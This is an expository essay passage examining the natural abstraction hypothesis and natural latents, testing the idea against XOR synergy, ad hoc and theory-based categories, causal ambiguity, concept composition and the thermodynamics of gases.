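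In his reply to Harwood, Wentworth accepted that minds need mostly the same surroundings but denied that the other conditions apply to sufficiently capable minds. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He said that capable minds with different goals failing to converge would be one of the clearest refutations of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The goals do have to reward general abilities. He had given Soto the example of a game whose players don't find out what counts as winning until late in the game. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information that would help with many possible goals.

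Wentworth also expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural concepts. Weaker minds use different parts of the set, while stronger ones can pick up any of these concepts as needed. A mind could manage without them, but it would need vastly more computation or data.

This version is much weaker than the claim that different minds will have the same concepts, because it predicts which concepts a capable mind could learn but does little to predict which ones it will have. People needed years of study to understand the dance honeybees use to report where nectar is, and they succeeded because they wanted to understand bees. The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that concepts will be discrete, since in the earlier random walk the position at any step separates the past from the future equally well.

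Minds with the same senses can also agree on a wrong category because they share the same input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) had nine methods sort everyday items into categories and compared the results with people's own. Four of the methods started from the same numerical representations of words, and all four put "crowbar" among the birds because its representation was so close to that of "crow".

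### Information that no single part carries

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be their exclusive-or. Apart from the labels, this is the earlier example of two coins and a record of whether they match, which has no exact natural latent under strong redundancy and only the whole data set under weak redundancy. The errors under strong redundancy, in bits, are:

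| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of the three redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All three observables | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Knowing X1 removes none of the dependence, because X2 and X3 then determine each other. No function of the data has a lower total error than a constant function, so the account has no concept for data that follow a simple rule.

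Grouping the observables doesn't help much, because an observer can get any of the three as her concept by choosing how to group them. If X1 and X2 form one block and X3 the other, the natural latent is X3. Grouping X1 with X3 gives X2, and grouping X2 with X3 gives X1.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work raised the same problem for dogs. A single atom isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, because the difference lies in how the atoms are arranged. A larger chunk or a strand of DNA might be enough. But the reader also imagined a tiny machine, with every atom in its place, whose activity can't be identified from any small part. One of its arms could be in the same position whether the machine was gathering material or travelling.

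The reader suggested looking at the animal over time. Each frame of a film shows the whole arrangement, which is enough to recognise a dog. This can work because information that is synergistic within a frame can be redundant across frames, as in the exclusive-or example. Suppose a hidden fair bit R determines whether every triple of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, and each triple is otherwise random. One or two bits from a triple give no information about R, but a whole triple determines it. The triples are also independent given R, so R is an exact natural latent if each triple counts as one observable.

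However, a dog's size, markings and limp also persist from one frame to the next. A mediator between the frames has to include them, so the natural latent of the film is this particular dog. To get the general concept "dog", the observer has to compare different animals, so she must already have divided the world into animal-sized pieces. The reader found the reply unambitious anyway, since many concepts seem to describe how things are arranged at a single moment.

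A more ambitious proposal is to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. This fits everyday recognition better than either form of redundancy, because people can recognise a dog when much of it is out of sight. The hope is that some approximate form of mediation would follow. One obstacle is that information can be hidden in the data so that 2% of the variables reveal it completely while any smaller number reveals nothing. Constructions that use exclusive-ors need enormous variables to do this, so one suggested remedy was to limit how much information each variable can hold. That limit would have to be very tight, because Adi Shamir's 1979 method for dividing a secret among many people needs only 20 bits per variable for a million variables. It is still an open question whether a better condition exists.

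### Categories built for a purpose

In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to take from a burning house. These categories go against the correlations in the environment, and they are much less established in people's memories than "fruit" or "furniture". But some members are still better examples than others, as strongly as in ordinary categories.

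Suppose an item is worth taking from the house if it is both precious and portable, and that these two features are independent and each hold for half of all items. There is then no correlation for a concept to explain. Conditioning on the category "worth taking" creates one, because a precious item that isn't worth taking can't be portable. The category has a mediation error of 0.19 bits, and each feature alone leaves half a bit of uncertainty about whether an item belongs to it. A constant has neither error, so by the account's own measure nobody should have this concept.

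Adding the goal to the observables can make "worth taking" a natural latent, but it can do the same for any function of the features. Let X1 be the two features, and let X2 be whether the owner is later glad to have taken the item. If she is glad exactly when it was precious and portable, "worth taking" is an exact natural latent of X1 and X2. But any other function of X1 is also an exact natural latent if X2 reports its value. The goal therefore selects the concept, and the two conditions rule nothing out. The information bottleneck also depends on a goal, but it makes the choice explicit by requiring a target.

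The account does better at explaining why the two kinds of category differ. Someone who doesn't yet know what she will need to predict has good reason to remember variables that explain many correlations, and to construct other categories when a goal requires them. This fits Barsalou's finding about memory, though other theories could explain it too.

Laws are also human inventions, but they fit the account fairly well. Police officers, courts and ordinary citizens all carry information about what the law is, so an outsider could recover much of it from separate parts of a society. To change the law, she would have to change what people do, not just sort her data differently. Similarly, an observer could learn the concept "kosher animal" from the people who keep the rules, but not by studying only animals. If such concepts are natural latents, they are latents over people's behaviour rather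 than over the things people sort. The same may be true of "justice", to the extent that it depends on human instincts with a long and partly accidental history.

### Theories that supply the correlations

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity and correlated features aren't enough to hold a concept together. Any two objects have countless features in common, so people need a reason to pay attention to particular ones. Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories about the world provide that reason. In one of their examples, a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Jumping into pools is probably not part of anyone's concept of a drunk person, but others conclude that he is drunk because they know what alcohol does to judgement.

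A hidden variable can handle this case easily if the probabilities are available. Suppose one guest in ten is drunk, and a drunk guest is a hundred times as likely as a sober one to jump in fully dressed. Seeing a guest do so then raises the probability that he is drunk from 10% to about 92%. But hardly anyone has seen enough people jump in fully dressed to estimate that factor, so people must get it from their theory of how alcohol affects behavior.

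Wentworth's observer never has this problem, because she can learn the whole joint distribution before she looks for latents. One could treat the theory itself as a latent variable that explains many kinds of drunken behaviour. That variable would have to assign a probability to behaviour nobody has observed, and the mediation and redundancy conditions don't determine that probability. Murphy and Medin's objection doesn't refute the theorems, but it means that much of concept formation happens before they apply.

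### Causes and combinations

Suppose two newspapers print the same main headline every day and are otherwise unrelated. The headline is a natural latent of the two papers. Both may get it from a news agency, or the second paper may copy the first. The joint distribution is the same either way. But if someone persuades the first editor to change the headline, the second paper's headline will change only if the second paper copies the first. Finding a natural latent therefore doesn't show whether it is a common cause or a summary of what one paper passed on to the other.

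Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that the account can identify causes. They take the joint distribution as given and use their diagrams only to express its properties, so the arrows don't have to represent causes. Suppose one of two newspapers copies its headline from the other. An observer could find out which one copies by adding experiments to her data, recording which editor someone persuaded to change the headline and what both papers printed afterwards. But she would need some idea of the possible causes to know which experiments to record, and for ordinary days the natural latent would still be the headline.

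The account also does little to explain how concepts combine. Shani rates how well ten mathematical frameworks support thirteen operations that people and machines perform on concepts, such as learning, comparing and revising them. Natural latents draw on two of these frameworks, probability and information theory, which together naturally support eight of the operations, including abstraction, learning and communication. Composition, which builds a complex concept out of simpler ones, is the only operation for which both receive the lowest rating. Logic, algebra and category theory all receive the highest rating for it. The ratings are Shani's own judgement, and a low rating means that the operation may still be possible but needs machinery beyond the framework itself.

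Someone who knows how likely each feature is for pets and for fish still can't work out what pet fish are like. Suppose that 10% of pets are fish, 1% of fish are pets, 10% of pets are orange and 5% of fish are orange. With these figures, all pet fish could be orange, or none of them could be.

The combination works if each feature depends on only one of the two concepts. For example, being a fish might determine whether an animal has scales, and being a pet might determine whether it has a name. Condensation goes a little further, since it can attach an oak to both "tree" and a particular hillside. But it has no special way to represent who does what to whom, so it doesn't explain how the same three concepts can form both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Supporters see natural latents as parts for building richer structures. This is a reasonable plan, but the theorems about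 agreement don't yet cover such structures.

### Does even the gas require choices?

A gas is the account's best example, so an objection that holds for gases would be serious. Philosophers have long argued that nobody can derive thermodynamics from the motion of molecules without extra assumptions. Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis conclude that even energy and temperature depend partly on how observers choose to describe a gas.

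Their clearest example is entropy. To calculate it, a physicist counts the arrangements of molecules that fit her measurements. Positions and momenta vary continuously, so she first has to divide the possible states into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't determine how large these should be. But as long as the cells are small, their size doesn't affect the differences in entropy between states. Each molecule has three coordinates of position and three of momentum, so halving the cell width in all six adds 6 bits per molecule to the entropy at any temperature. She can also still infer the same temperature from either of two distant chunks of gas.

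Critics also point out that temperature has no single physical basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, even though it contains no molecules. This is a problem for equating temperature with one microscopic quantity, but not for natural latents, because the condition Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) allows f1 and f2 to be different functions. If X1 is the air in the oven and X2 is the radiation, an observer can calculate the same temperature from either, using a different function for each.

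The objection is much stronger when X1 and X2 are the states of the gas at two different times. In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at either time determines its exact state at the other, so the natural latent is the complete list of positions and velocities. Energy becomes the natural latent only if the observer's measurements have limited precision. The critics are therefore right that the physics alone doesn't pick out energy, and Wentworth had made a similar concession to Soto.

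An observer has to choose some level of precision, but nearly every choice a real observer could make has the same result. Suppose each collision makes the uncertainty about a molecule ten times larger. An observer who measures to ten decimal places can follow it for about ten collisions, and one who measures to a hundred places can follow it for about a hundred. In ordinary air a molecule has several billion collisions a second, so observers with very different instruments all lose the details almost immediately and are left with the same few quantities. The choice of what to measure matters more for everyday objects such as forests, which keep far more of their details from one day to the next than a gas does.

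The objection also affects the hope that scientific concepts will survive a change of theory. Physicists had to rewrite Newton's theory in terms of curved spacetime, which he never used, to make precise the claim that general relativity reduces to his theory when gravity is weak and speeds are low. The philosopher Samuel Fletcher showed in 2019 that this limit can be defined in several ways, depending on which observable quantities the approximation has to preserve. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee also depends on the choice of observables, since the two theories predict nearly the same positions for most planets over a few years but differ on the slow drift of Mercury's orbit.
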